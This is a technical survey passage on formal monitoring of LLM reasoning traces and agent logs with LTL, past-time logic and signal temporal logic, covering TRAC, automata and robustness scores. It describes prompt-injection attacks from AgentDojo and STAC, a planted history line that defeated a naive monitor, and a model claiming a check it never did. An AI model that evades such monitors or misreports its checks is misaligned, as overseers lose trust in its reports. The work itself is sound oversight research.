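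VLTL-Bench has only 43 logical templates, so perfect scores with placeholders don't show that structure is easy in general. Bayat, Ozay and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Abstraction-Based Control with LLM-Enhanced NL-to-LTL Translation*, generated 1,475 random formulas, many of them far larger than those templates, and had language models paraphrase the English descriptions. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, translating 69% correctly. Accuracy fell as the formulas became larger and more deeply nested, while the length of the English sentence mattered much less. Some of the errors again came from the English. After inspecting the paraphrases that no model had translated correctly, the researchers rewrote 29.3% of all paraphrases, which raised the average score by about ten percentage points. When the propositions stood for coloured regions that a robot could visit, Opus 4.7 scored 48%.

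The newest figures come from Schön and colleagues, who tested current models on three sets of robot instructions. They also trained a small classifier that answers multiple-choice questions about the sentence instead of writing a formula freely.

| Test set | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | Small classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errands with numbered places and objects | 91.0% | 88.5% | 80.0% |
| Nested formulas over five colours | 74.0% | 73.3% | 66.3% |
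| Commands for a mine rover | 97.2% | 96.2% | 95.4% |

Most ordering rules for reasoning, like most of the errands and rover commands, are combinations of standard patterns. Grounding should also be easier with five labels than with all the objects in a warehouse. I therefore expect a current model to translate a rule like "after a revision, check again before answering" correctly about 90% of the time or more, though nobody seems to have tested this on rules about reasoning steps. The classifier has 421 million parameters and runs on a Raspberry Pi. For the errands and the rover commands, it only picks patterns from a fixed catalogue and fills in their blanks, much as a user of DECLARE does. Its score on the rover commands suggests that this is enough when the catalogue covers the rules people want.

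The remaining errors are hard to spot because a wrong formula usually looks fine. Quansah and Bonnah (2026) report in *NeuroNL2LTL* that 93.7% of their system's outputs were well-formed but only 27.8% had the right meaning. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) describe a requirement that only the person who started a call may talk and everyone else may only listen. The models often formalised only one half of this requirement.

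There are two practical ways to catch such errors. One is to turn the formula back into English and ask the user to confirm the result, as Bayat and colleagues do using fixed grammatical rules. This helps if the user notices the difference between "if there is a revision" and "always, if there is a revision", but they may not. The other is to try the formula on short traces whose verdicts are obvious. Anand and colleagues automate this with two language models. One writes the rules, the other writes test traces and labels them as compliant or not, and both revise their work until the verdicts match. They point out that agreement is evidence, but not proof, that the rules are right.

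Even a few test traces can catch mistakes in an ordering rule. For "after a revision, check again before answering", Mia's trace should fail, and the same trace with a check added before the answer should pass. The version without G accepts both, so Mia's trace exposes the error. A trace that ends after the revision should also pass, but it fails if the rule uses U instead of W.

### What LTL cannot express

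LTL cannot express some requirements. Suppose an agent switches a website's maintenance mode on and off with a single toggle command. If the mode starts off and must end off, the trace must contain an even number of toggles. LTL can express "exactly two toggles" or any other fixed number, but not "an even number" for traces of any length. This is because LTLf has exactly the power of first-order logic over finite traces, which is less than that of regular expressions (*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces*, 2020). With t for a toggle and n for any other step, the regular expression (n\* t n\* t)\* n\* matches the traces with an even number of toggles. De Giacomo and Vardi proposed a stronger logic, LDLf, which *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (2014) describes as adding regular expressions to LTLf. In *Automata Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*, Smith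 and Vardi (2021) get the same power as LDLf by putting automata into the formulas. They show that deciding whether any trace can satisfy a formula stays in the same complexity class as for LTL.

It is often simpler to track the switch in the labelling function, which may use the whole history and so can supply a proposition maintenance_on. The rule is then F(last ∧ ¬maintenance_on), which is ordinary LTLf.

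Linear temporal logic can express "at least one check in every ten steps", though clumsily, by writing out all ten positions with nested next operators. It can't express "at least 5% of all steps are checks", because that rule compares two counts that can grow without limit. Regular expressions can't express it either. Elkoussy and Perez keep a separate record of totals, such as the number of tool calls, which their rules can refer to. For a rate that changes during the run, one can compute it at every step and set a limit on it in signal temporal logic.

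Ordinary LTL also can't match data between steps. Its propositions are fixed in advance, so it can require a check before the answer but not a check of the same value. First-order LTL adds variables:

∀x G(answer(x) → O check(x))

For every value x, an answer of x needs a check of x at the same step or earlier. In Mia's trace the model checked 9 dollars and answered 12, so the trace violates this rule, which doesn't need to mention revisions. The rule arguably best expresses what the author wanted, but it needs a labelling function that can extract the values reliably. Agents often need such rules. In the travel example of Anand and colleagues, a distance check from Toronto to Chicago must not permit a booking from Toronto to Montreal. Elkoussy and Perez handle variables by collecting the values that occur in a trace and checking one copy of the rule for each. *Linear Temporal Logic Modulo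 Theories over Finite Traces* (2022) also lets a rule compare a value at one step with its value at the next, as in "the remaining budget never rises", and proves that such comparisons take the logic beyond LTLf.

Some requirements concern more than one possible future. A system that searches for a proof may try several continuations from the same point and abandon most of them. We may want to require that, from every point in the search, some continuation still reaches an answer. LTL cannot express this because its formulas are evaluated on one path at a time. Computation tree logic (CTL) adds quantifiers over paths, with A for every continuation and E for at least one, and the requirement becomes AG EF answer. Checking it requires the whole tree of continuations, not just the log of a single path.

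Finally, hyperproperties compare separate runs. "The same question always gets the same answer" is an example, since no single trace can show a violation. HyperLTL extends LTL with variables that stand for whole traces, so a formula can compare the answers from two runs.

The medical assistant needs a rule of this kind as well. An ordering rule can require it to open the patient's record before it recommends a drug, but an assistant that opens the record and then recommends ibuprofen whatever the record contains would still pass. Checking whether the record affects the recommendation requires comparing runs in which the patient asks the same question and only the record changes.

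## Checking a trace against an LTL rule

Once a run is over, software can check it by applying the definitions of the operators. It works backwards from the last step, noting which parts of the formula are true at each step. Past operators need a forward pass. Checking a formula with ten parts against a trace of 139 steps takes about 1,400 of these small calculations, which a computer does in no noticeable time.

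A monitor that follows a live run has only the steps taken so far. The agent may be about to send an email or delete a file, so the monitor has to report whether those steps already determine that the run satisfies or violates the rule.

### Verdicts on an unfinished trace

In 2006, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart introduced three verdicts for this situation. The verdict is "satisfied" if every possible continuation would satisfy the rule, "violated" if every possible continuation would violate it, and "undecided" otherwise. After the first two steps of Mia's trace, setup and derive, "no answer before a check" is undecided, since the model could either check or answer next. The check at step 3 makes the verdict "satisfied", whatever steps follow. If the model had answered at step 3 instead, it would have violated the rule, and no later check could have changed the verdict.

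A bad prefix is a beginning of a trace that violates the rule however the trace continues. *A Symbolic Approach to Safety LTL Synthesis* (2017) defines a safety rule as one whose every violation has a bad prefix, so such a rule can fail before the trace ends. The rule F check ("there is a check") has no bad prefixes, because the next step could always be a check. A monitor for this rule can report success as soon as a check appears, but it can report failure only when the run is over.

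A formula is a safety rule if it contains no U or F after being rewritten so that ¬ appears only directly in front of propositions. The re-check rule for Mia's trace, G(revise → ((¬answer) W check)), passes this quick test because its only temporal operators are G and W. A formula that fails the test may still be a safety rule, but known methods can take exponential time to decide this for an arbitrary formula.

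Some rules never get a definite verdict before the end of a run. For example, G(revise → F derive) requires every revision to be followed by a derivation. Before the run ends, a missing derivation can still come, and another revision can still follow, so the rule can be neither definitely violated nor definitely satisfied. The verdict is therefore the same after step 4 of Mia's trace, when a revision still lacks a derivation, and after step 5, when none does, even though this difference matters in practice.

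*Progression- vs Automata-based Anticipatory Monitoring of LTL over Finite Traces (Extended Version)* (Winkler, Klassen and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts suited to finite traces. The monitor determines whether the trace would satisfy the rule if it ended now, and whether any continuation could change that. In the table, "passing" and "failing" could still change, while "passed" and "failed" are permanent.

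| Rule | 1 setup | 2 derive | 3 check | 4 revise | 5 derive | 6 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (¬answer) W check | passing | passing | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| F check | failing | failing | passed | passed | passed | passed |
| G(revise → F derive) | passing | passing | passing | failing | passing | passing |
| G(revise → ((¬answer) W check)) | passing | passing | passing | passing | passing | failed |

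With only three verdicts, the first two rows would both show "undecided" twice and then "satisfied", even though a run that stops after step 2 obeys the first rule and breaks the second. "Failing" is therefore the verdict to check for when an agent proposes to stop. Winkler and colleagues point out that safety rules never get this verdict, because any violation of a safety rule is permanent as soon as it happens.

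### Compiling the rule into an automaton

Most monitors for LTL run a finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed set of states and a table that gives the next state for every combination of current state and labels. For the re-check rule, three states are enough. "Clear" means that no revision is waiting for a check, "pending" means that one is, and "broken" means that the model has answered while one was. If every step has a single label, the table looks like this:

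| Current state | check | revise | answer | setup or derive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clear | clear | pending | clear | clear |
| pending | clear | pending | broken | pending |
| broken | broken | broken | broken | broken |

The monitor starts in "clear" and is still there after step 3 of Mia's trace. The revision at step 4 moves it to "pending", the derivation at step 5 leaves it there, and the answer at step 6 moves it to "broken".

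The software that builds the automaton also works out the verdict for each state in advance. A trace may end in "clear" or "pending" without breaking the rule, but the machine can still reach "broken" from either state, so the verdict for both is "passing". The machine cannot return to either state from "broken", so the verdict there is "failed". Each new step then takes one table lookup.

### Rewriting the rule by progression

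Progression works on the formula itself. After each step, the monitor replaces the formula with a new one that says what the rest of the trace must satisfy. It can do this because every temporal operator splits into a part about the current step and a part about later ones. If φ′ stands for the result of progressing φ, the replacements are:

| Formula | Replacement after reading a step |
|---|---|
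| p | true if the step has the label p, otherwise false |
| ¬φ | ¬φ′ |
| φ ∧ ψ | φ′ ∧ ψ′ |
| X φ | φ |
| F φ | φ′ ∨ F φ |
| G φ | φ′ ∧ G φ |
| φ U ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ U ψ)) |
| φ W ψ | ψ′ ∨ (φ′ ∧ (φ W ψ)) |

The monitor then simplifies the result, so that "true ∧ φ" becomes φ and "false ∧ φ" becomes false. The verdict is "satisfied" if the whole formula reduces to true and "violated" if it reduces to false.

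For the re-check rule, let N stand for (¬answer) W check and R for the whole rule, G(revise → N).

| Step | Label | What the rest of the trace must satisfy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | setup | R |
| 2 | derive | R |
| 3 | check | R |
| 4 | revise | N ∧ R |
| 5 | derive | N ∧ R |
| 6 | answer | false |

At steps 1 to 3, "revise" is false, so the if–then statement inside R is true and only R remains to be checked. At step 4, "revise" is true, so N also applies from this step on. The step is not a check, so the first half of N's replacement is false. It is not an answer either, so the second half reduces to N, and the rest of the trace must satisfy both N and R. Step 5 is also neither a check nor an answer, so the formula does not change. Step 6 is an answer but not a check, so both halves of N's replacement are false, and so is the whole formula. If the model had checked the 12 dollars before answering,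 N would have become true at the check, and the answer would have left R unchanged.

The three formulas in the last column correspond to the three states of the automaton. R is "clear", N ∧ R is "pending" and false is "broken". Building an automaton means working out all the possible remaining formulas in advance, while progression works out only those that the given trace leads to.

A run that obeys the re-check rule ends with R, which is neither true nor false, so the final step needs separate treatment. Winkler and colleagues mark that step with a special proposition, last, and change its replacements. Nothing can come later, so F φ and G φ both become φ′, X φ becomes false and weak next becomes true. When a trace is monitored live, the last step isn't known in advance, so their monitor progresses the formula twice at every step, once as if the trace ended there and once as if it continued.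 The first result shows whether the rule is passing or failing, and the monitor uses the second to test whether any continuation could change that verdict.

Without this test, progression can miss a violation that is already inevitable. Suppose a support agent must hand every case to a person at some point, F handover, but must never do so after closing the case, G(close → G ¬handover). If the agent closes a case it hasn't handed over, the remaining formula includes F handover ∧ G ¬handover, which no continuation can satisfy. But the simplifications above don't reduce this to false, so a monitor that only rewrites formulas would keep reporting "undecided".

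### What a monitor costs

In the worst case, the number of states in the automaton grows doubly exponentially, roughly as 2 to the power of 2ⁿ for a formula of size n. For n = 5, that is more than four billion states. Most single rules need far fewer, and the re-check rule needs only three. G(revise → F derive) needs two states, but a single formula joining twenty unrelated rules of this form needs more than a million, because the states must distinguish every combination of rules that still require a later step. Twenty separate automata would need only forty states in total, but checking the rules separately would not reveal conflicts between them, like the one about handovers.

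Progression also has a bad worst case, because one step can double the size of the formula. After 50 steps, it could in theory be 2⁵⁰ times as long. Winkler and colleagues found that formulas rarely grow like this in practice. In one test, they took event logs from real organisations, automatically extracted DECLARE rules from each log, joined them into one formula and monitored traces from the same log. With a limit of three minutes per pair, progression finished 97% of the 3,637 pairs of formula and trace, while the automaton-based monitor finished 72%. Nearly all of the automaton-based monitor's failures happened while it was still building the automaton.

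When the automaton was built, it was usually faster than progression, with a median time of 0.01 seconds for a whole trace against 0.19. Both times are negligible compared with the time a language model takes to write the trace. Winkler and colleagues also tried a combination that starts with progression and switches to the automaton if it becomes ready, which finished 98% of cases. Progression has a clearer advantage for rules that compare numbers between steps, such as "the remaining budget never rises", where it handled 32 of 36 examples and the automaton method handled 19.

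Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2026), in *Automata-less Monitoring via Trace-Checking*, avoid the automaton for a large class of rules by evaluating the formula directly on the trace so far, as one would for a finished run. This works for safety rules because a trace that violates one can't later satisfy it. It could mislead for a rule like G(revise → F derive), where a failure after step 4 may be only temporary. The computation required is polynomial in the size of the trace and of the formula. The method covers "intentionally" safe formulas, which roughly means that every bad prefix contains the full explanation of the failure, and the corresponding class of formulas for which every success shows early. Brunello and colleagues prove that every LTLf formula in the standard safety fragment qualifies, so there is no need to test whether the method applies to these rules.

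Any of these methods is fast enough to check a handful of ordering rules on a reasoning trace. The choice of method matters more for a company that wants to monitor hundreds of procedures at once.

### TRAC

Temporal Rule Assessment and Compliance (TRAC), the monitor that Alamdari and colleagues designed for language models, uses progression. After each output from the model, it does the following:

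1. The labelling function reads the history and returns the labels that hold at this step.
2. TRAC progresses the formula using these labels.
3. If the formula has changed, TRAC adds the step, its labels and the new formula to a record called the witness.
4. It reports "satisfied" if the formula is true, "violated" if it is false, and "not violated or satisfied yet" otherwise.

On Mia's trace with the re-check rule, the formula changes only twice, so the witness contains the revision at step 4 and the answer at step 6. Those are the two steps a reviewer would need to look at. With a trace of several hundred steps, that saves a lot of reading. Progression also keeps every rule separate and readable, so a user can add or remove one during a run without rebuilding an automaton. (Extensions of TRAC predict violations and try to prevent them.)

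Alamdari and colleagues prove that TRAC is sound. If it reports a violation, no continuation of the trace can satisfy the rule, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. The theorem assumes a perfect labelling function, which assigns every label that applies and no others. A language model can mislabel steps, so when one does the labelling, the guarantee applies to the labels but not to the text they describe. Suppose Mia's model had checked the 12 dollars before answering, and the labeller had mistaken that check for a derivation. TRAC would then report a permanent violation even though the trace obeyed the rule.

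The theorem also doesn't guarantee that TRAC reaches a verdict as early as possible. TRAC doesn't test whether any continuation could still satisfy the remaining formula, so it can miss inevitable violations like the one about handovers. Alamdari and colleagues cite an argument that formulas with this problem seldom occur in real specifications. That seems right for single rules but less certain for long lists of rules written by different people.

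One wrong label can make a whole run count as a violation, so Alamdari and colleagues use a variant for auditing, TRAC with Reset, that restores the original formula after every definite verdict and can then count repeated violations. But the reset can change what a rule means. On Mia's trace, the check at step 3 satisfies (¬answer) W check, so the variant restores the formula. No check occurs between the reset and the answer at step 6, so the variant reports a violation even though the trace obeys the rule. One remedy is to have the labelling function supply a proposition, checked, that stays true after the first check, and to write the rule as G(answer → checked). This version never becomes permanently satisfied mid-trace, so a successful check doesn't trigger the reset.

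### Language models as judges

A simpler approach is to give a language model the log and the rules in English and ask which steps broke which rules. Alamdari and colleagues compared this approach with TRAC. Their experiments, like the others on trace checking described below, used logs of agents' actions rather than written reasoning.

The agents worked in the three environments used to test the labellers: the logistics puzzle, the cooking game and the simulated science laboratory. Their prompts included instructions to follow a set of rules, but the agents sometimes broke them. In the puzzle, one truck had to deliver 20 packages under 27 rules, such as "package2 should be delivered before package1 is delivered". One cooking rule required the agent to examine each item in the step after taking it.

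Some judges received only the log and the rules. Others also received one to three examples of obeying and breaking each rule, and a third group received the correct labels for every step as well. In the competing method, a language model only labelled the steps, and TRAC with Reset computed the verdicts. Alamdari and colleagues scored each method over 40 runs with F1, which combines precision (the share of reported violations that were real) and recall (the share of real violations that the method reported) and is low if either is low.

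TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three environments. Even with a small model as the labeller, it did better than the largest models used as judges. Giving the judges the correct labels didn't reliably help them, which suggests their main difficulty was tracking the order of events rather than recognising them.

However, the design of the test favoured TRAC. Alamdari and colleagues defined the right answers by running TRAC with Reset on perfect labels. The version with a language model as labeller used the same formulas and monitor, so it could lose points only through wrong labels. A judge could also lose points by interpreting an English rule differently from the formula. For example, another cooking rule forbids taking the knife unless the agent cuts something within the next four steps, and a violation must be reported only at the fourth of those steps. A judge that correctly recognised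 the knife was unnecessary but reported the violation at the step where the agent took it would presumably get no credit. A fairer comparison would use violations marked by people working from the English rules.

The labeller also had an easier task because it answered narrow questions about one action at a time, while a judge had to go through the whole log for every rule.

### How judges fail as traces grow

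A second set of experiments avoided most of these problems. Alamdari and colleagues generated traces of random events, such as a red oval with the number 19 next to a deer, so that nobody could dispute the labels or guess what would come next. The judges only had to decide whether a complete trace satisfied a rule. Half the traces did, so guessing would score about 50%.

The simple rule was F(A ∧ X F B), which requires event A and then, at some later step, event B. The complex rule was a tree of such requirements with 16 alternative paths, all ending in the same event. The researchers varied one thing at a time:

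| What varied | Simple rule | Complex rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps between the relevant events, from 1 to 1,000 | Smaller models got worse from a gap of about 10 and ended near chance; the strongest stayed accurate | The strongest models also got worse, and smaller ones fell to chance |
| Rules to judge at once, from 1 to 20 | Smaller models got notably worse | The strongest models got worse too |
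| Things described in each step | Smaller models got worse; the strongest held up | The strongest models got worse too |

TRAC didn't take part, because with correct labels it makes no mistakes on such traces whatever their length.

These gaps are realistic for reasoning, because in traces of well over a hundred steps, such as those from DeepSeek-R1, a revision and the check that should follow it can easily be more than ten steps apart. But most ordering rules for reasoning are closer to the simple rule than to a tree with 16 paths, and the strongest models handled the simple rule well.

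In a further test with seven kinds of rule, the researchers tried three wordings: informal English, precise English, and precise English with the LTL formula added. None reliably improved accuracy across models and rules.

The judges had to reason without tools. They were models of the generation of GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones would probably stay accurate for longer. More importantly, a judge that can run code could translate the rule into a formula and call a monitor, which is how TRAC divides the work. The experiments are a good argument for leaving the bookkeeping to a program, but they don't show that a language model with access to such a program would be a poor auditor.

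### When the log leaves things out

Checking order works well when every event in the rule is recorded explicitly in the log. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) describes a small system in which a main agent answers questions about the weather and passes greetings and farewells to two other agents. One rule says that after a transfer to the greeting agent, the next call must be the greeting and the one after that must return control to the main agent. These are all tool calls, so the monitor can read them directly from the log. When all three agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, there were no violations in ten runs. When the two helper agents used a much smaller Llama model, some runs broke the rules, mostly because calls were made in the wrong order or control was not returned to the main agent.

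Developers can therefore use the rules as a regression test whenever they change a model, although ten runs without a violation are weak evidence of reliability.

Logs from other people's benchmarks are harder to work with. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks of attacks on agents. In AgentDojo, attackers hide instructions in material that the agent reads, such as an email. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls in which each call looks harmless until the last one does the damage. They checked the runs with MonPoly, a monitor that uses metric first-order temporal logic, which adds variables and time limits to the operators of LTL.

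The researchers wrote five general rules with the precedence pattern. Each requires an approval before a risky action, such as deleting something, paying someone or sending data outside. The rule for deletions is

G ∀a (destructive(a) → O approved(a))

The rules flagged 347 of the 483 STAC chains (71.8%) and 1,354 of the 1,931 successful AgentDojo attacks (70.1%). They also flagged 36 of 123 harmless AgentDojo runs (29.3%). At those rates, if one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, about one flagged run in forty would contain one.

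The AgentDojo traces contain no approvals, so the second half of the rule is never true, and "no deletion without approval" becomes "no deletion". Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that a list of forbidden keywords would have given the same verdicts. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, where honest users also pay people, the rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. Similarly, if a labeller misses every check, "no answer before a check" becomes "no answer".

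The logic worked correctly. MonPoly, two other independent monitoring tools and the researchers' own program all flagged the same 347 STAC chains. But the labelling program had two errors. It treated any tool name containing "ack" as an approval, which included unrelated tools for the messaging service Slack, and it mislabelled some read-only calls as approvals or payments. After the researchers fixed both errors, detection on AgentDojo rose from 61.6% to 70.1%, and false alarms fell from 31.7% to 29.3%.

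An alarm is also of limited use if it comes after the harmful call has run. In 52.4% of the successful AgentDojo attacks, a rule fired before the final harmful call, typically one call earlier. In another 17.7%, it fired at that call, which is early enough only if the software can stop the call before it runs.

Rules that use more of the history did better when the log recorded that history. One such rule checks where a payee's name came from, not just whether a payment took place. But attackers can write into the history, and a single planted line defeated a naive check of this kind in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. Tying each value to the lookup that produced it stopped this attack without losing detections or adding false alarms. In written reasoning, the comparable trick would be to write "I have checked this" without checking, and there is no lookup to tie that statement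 to.

### Choosing a logic

LTL doesn't suit every rule, and some rules need no temporal logic at all. Kekatos and colleagues distinguish rules by what they depend on. A ban on certain tools depends only on the current call, so an ordinary filter is enough. A rule that the agent may pay only someone it has looked up requires variables to match names between steps. A rule requiring consent within the last 24 hours needs a clock. Whether a message is insulting depends on the meaning of its text, so the labelling function or another classifier has to decide it.

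Ferrando (2026) concludes in *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* that a system should run different monitors side by side. In the main example, an agent responds to computer incidents. A temporal monitor checks that the agent has approval and a recent backup before it makes repairs, and an ordinary program checks where the agent sends its report and what the report contains. Ferrando's software translates their verdicts into a common vocabulary, such as "permit", "reject" and "inconclusive", so a single policy can combine them. When Ferrando removed either monitor, the remaining one didn't cover all the requirements.

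The information a monitor receives limits it more than the choice of logic does. Ferrando proves that if two histories give a monitor the same input but require different verdicts, no monitor with that input can be right about both. Mia's five labels, for example, don't record which result a check examined, so a trace that rechecks the old 9 dollars after revising has the same labels as one that checks the new 12 dollars. No formula over those labels can distinguish the two traces, in LTL or any stronger logic.

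Leaving out irrelevant steps can also change a verdict. Suppose a rule requires approval within the six steps before a repair, and an agent gets approval, runs ten diagnostic tests and then makes the repair. The agent breaks the rule on the full log. If someone filters out the diagnostics to save space, the approval appears to come right before the repair, and the agent passes. Rules that use only U, W, F and G are less sensitive to this because they don't count steps, but removing a step that carries one of their labels could still change the verdict.

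### Rules for conversations

A conversation is also a trace, with each message as a step. Order matters here because an attacker can spread a harmful request over many messages that each look innocent. *SpecGuard* (2026) treats such an attack as a violation of an explicit temporal rule that a program can check, whereas earlier defences mostly estimated the danger with learned scores or other classifiers.

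TemporalGuard, which Cohen, Havelund, Omer and Peled presented in July 2026, also applies temporal rules to conversations. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a study of ways to verify agents' plans, TemporalGuard uses a past-time logic and enforces its rules on the conversation so far. A formula that refers only to the past is true or false at every message, so a guard can decide whether to let a reply through without waiting for later messages.

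Such formulas are also cheap to monitor, because the value of each operator depends only on the current step and the step before. "φ since ψ" is true now if ψ is true now, or if φ is true now and "φ since ψ" was true one step ago. Take the strictest of the rules for Mia's trace, which requires a check before the answer with no derivation or revision since:

G(answer → ((¬(derive ∨ revise)) S check))

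However long the trace is, a monitor needs to store only one bit, which records whether the part after the arrow was true at the previous step. That part becomes true at the check in step 3 and false again at the revision in step 4. It is still false when the answer arrives, so the rule fails.

In a conversation, a bank could use this form to forbid its assistant from discussing an account unless the customer has proved their identity and hasn't logged out since:

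G(account → ((¬logout) S verified))

Verifying the customer afterwards doesn't undo a violation, so the guard has to evaluate the rule on each draft reply before sending it. By contrast, no draft reply can permanently violate a requirement that the assistant eventually return to an unanswered question, so until the conversation ends, the guard can only track which questions are still open.

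## Writing rules about changing numbers in signal temporal logic

Signal temporal logic (STL) can set limits on quantities such as how sure the model was at a step or how far its confidence fell. A label can't record these because it either applies to a step or doesn't. STL also gives each trace a score for the margin by which it passed or failed. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to verify agents, describes STL as natural for robots and other physical systems, where sensors supply the numbers. To use STL on written reasoning, someone first has to choose what to measure.

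### Numbers for each step

Numbers based on token probabilities take the least extra computation, because the network already produces those probabilities. Mao, Venkat and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence over Time*, average the probabilities of the tokens in each step. Other ways of combining them can give very different results. For example, if a step has nine tokens with probability 0.99 and one, perhaps a doubtful digit, with probability 0.20, the ordinary mean is 0.91 and the geometric mean is 0.84. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) defines the geometric mean for whole responses. *From Tokens to Steps* (2026) uses the lowest log probability in the step, which here is that of the 0.20 token. All of these measure how predictable the wording was, and predictable words with little content can dominate an average.

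A model can also rate itself. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) has the model write two percentages after each step, one for its confidence in that step and one for its confidence that every step so far is correct. The second number should normally fall as a trace grows. If each step is right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance that all steps so far are right is 0.95 after one step and 0.74 after six. A rule that requires this number to stay above 0.8 would fail at step 5, even though every step is equally likely to be right.

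Measuring agreement across samples requires running the model several times from the same point. At every step, *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) draws five samples and records the share that gives the most common answer. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) resamples the step itself and records the share of new versions that are consistent with the original. This takes a lot of computation, since five samples per step on a 139-step trace means 695 extra continuations. The same study also uses a probe, a program that estimates confidence from the network's internal activity. Unlike self-ratings, which need only the model's text, a probe needs access to that activity.

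### Time as a count of steps

Suppose that one of these methods gives Mia's trace the following confidence signal (the values are invented):

| Step | 1 setup | 2 derive | 3 check | 4 revise | 5 derive | 6 answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.95 |

STL formulas have the grammar

φ ::= true | f(s) ≥ 0 | ¬φ | φ ∧ φ | φ U[a,b] φ

where s is the current value of the signal and f is any function that returns a number. The statement s ≥ 0.5, for instance, is short for s − 0.5 ≥ 0. The operators F and G work as in LTL, except that F[a,b] and G[a,b], evaluated at step i, cover only steps i + a to i + b. Without bounds, they run to the end of the trace.

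STL's inventors designed it for continuous time, but *ReasonSTL* (2026) defines it for finite sequences, with whole-number time bounds. Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, point out that such bounds are measured in samples instead of seconds. In a reasoning trace, each sample is a step, so F[0,2] means "at this step or one of the next two". A three-word step and a page-long step of algebra each count as one step.

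### Computing robustness

If the threshold is 0.5, a true-or-false verdict is the same for 0.51 and 0.99. To separate signals that barely satisfy a rule from those that satisfy it comfortably, Fainekos and Pappas defined robustness as how much a signal can change before the verdict flips. They worked with metric temporal logic, which adds time bounds to LTL. Donzé and Maler (2010) restated their method for STL in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. This version uses only minimums, maximums and changes of sign, and it is still the most common one in testing and monitoring, according to *Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026).

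| Formula | Robustness at step i |
|---|---|
| s ≥ c | sᵢ − c |
| ¬φ | the robustness of φ with its sign reversed |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| G[a,b] φ | the smallest robustness of φ from step i + a to step i + b |
| F[a,b] φ | the largest robustness of φ from step i + a to step i + b |
| φ U[a,b] ψ | max over k from i + a to i + b of min(ψ at k, smallest φ from i to k − 1) |

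The robustness of a whole trace is the robustness value at step 1. For "eventually above 0.9", F(s > 0.9), the highest confidence is 0.95, so the robustness is 0.05. For "always at least 0.5", G(s ≥ 0.5), the lowest confidence is 0.55, so the robustness is also 0.05.

"Until" takes more work because it combines both operations. Consider a rule that confidence must return to 0.75 at some step after the first, without falling below 0.45 on the way:

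(s ≥ 0.45) U[1,5] (s ≥ 0.75)

Each of steps 2 to 6 is a candidate for the return. Steps 2, 3 and 4 are below 0.75, so they get negative scores. Step 5 exceeds 0.75 by 0.05, and the lowest earlier value, 0.55, exceeds 0.45 by 0.10. The smaller margin counts, so step 5 scores 0.05. Step 6 has margins of 0.20 and 0.10, so it scores 0.10. This is the best candidate, and the robustness is 0.10. (Definitions vary slightly. Donzé, Ferrère and Maler (2013), in *Efficient Robust Monitoring for STL*, also require the first condition at the step where the second becomes true, which makes no difference here.)

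A rule about drops compares neighbouring steps, which STL's basic statements can't do because each refers to a single moment. The usual solution is to compute a second signal, dᵢ = sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁, which is the change from the previous step. From step 2 on, the changes are −0.30, 0.10, −0.15, 0.25 and 0.15. "Never drops by more than 0.2" then becomes G(d ≥ −0.2), starting at step 2. The largest drop, 0.30, exceeds the limit by 0.10, so the robustness is −0.10.

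A trace satisfies the rule if its score is positive and violates it if the score is negative. A score of zero is inconclusive. The result stays the same if every value the rule tests is off by less than the size of the score. "Always at least 0.5" has a robustness score of 0.05, so it would still hold if every confidence value were off by less than 0.05. The rule about drops tests changes, each of which depends on two confidence values, so errors of 0.05 in opposite directions at steps 1 and 2 would be enough to bring its score of −0.10 to zero.

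A signal can change by any amount smaller than its robustness score without changing the verdict, and it may be able to change by more. An example from Fainekos and Pappas also applies to confidence. The rule "confidence is always either at least 0.6 or at most 0.6" can't fail, yet a signal that stays at exactly 0.6 has a robustness of zero.

### Which rules depend on order

Now put the same six values in ascending order: 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.90, 0.95.

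| Rule | Formula | Original order | Ascending order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventually above 0.9 | F(s > 0.9) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Always at least 0.5 | G(s ≥ 0.5) | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Never drops by more than 0.2 | G(d ≥ −0.2) | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Last two steps at least 0.75 | G[4,5](s ≥ 0.75) | 0.05 | 0.15 |

The first two scores stay the same because rearranging a list doesn't change its largest or smallest value. A single "always" or "eventually" over the whole trace therefore gives no information about order, even though it is written in a temporal logic. Several of the standard rules in research on confidence signals are of this kind. Mao and colleagues (2026) start their search for useful formulas from a list of simple templates. One requires every step to stay above a threshold, and another requires the signal to have low variance. Neither depends on order, but other templates do, including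 those that require high confidence at the start, high confidence at the end, or no sharp drop.

Rules on differences, bounded windows and nested operators can all capture order, though sometimes only a little of it. G[4,5] distinguishes the last two steps from the first four, but swapping steps 5 and 6 does not change the result. As in LTLf, the nested rules G F(s ≥ 0.5) and F G(s ≥ 0.5) both depend only on the last step.

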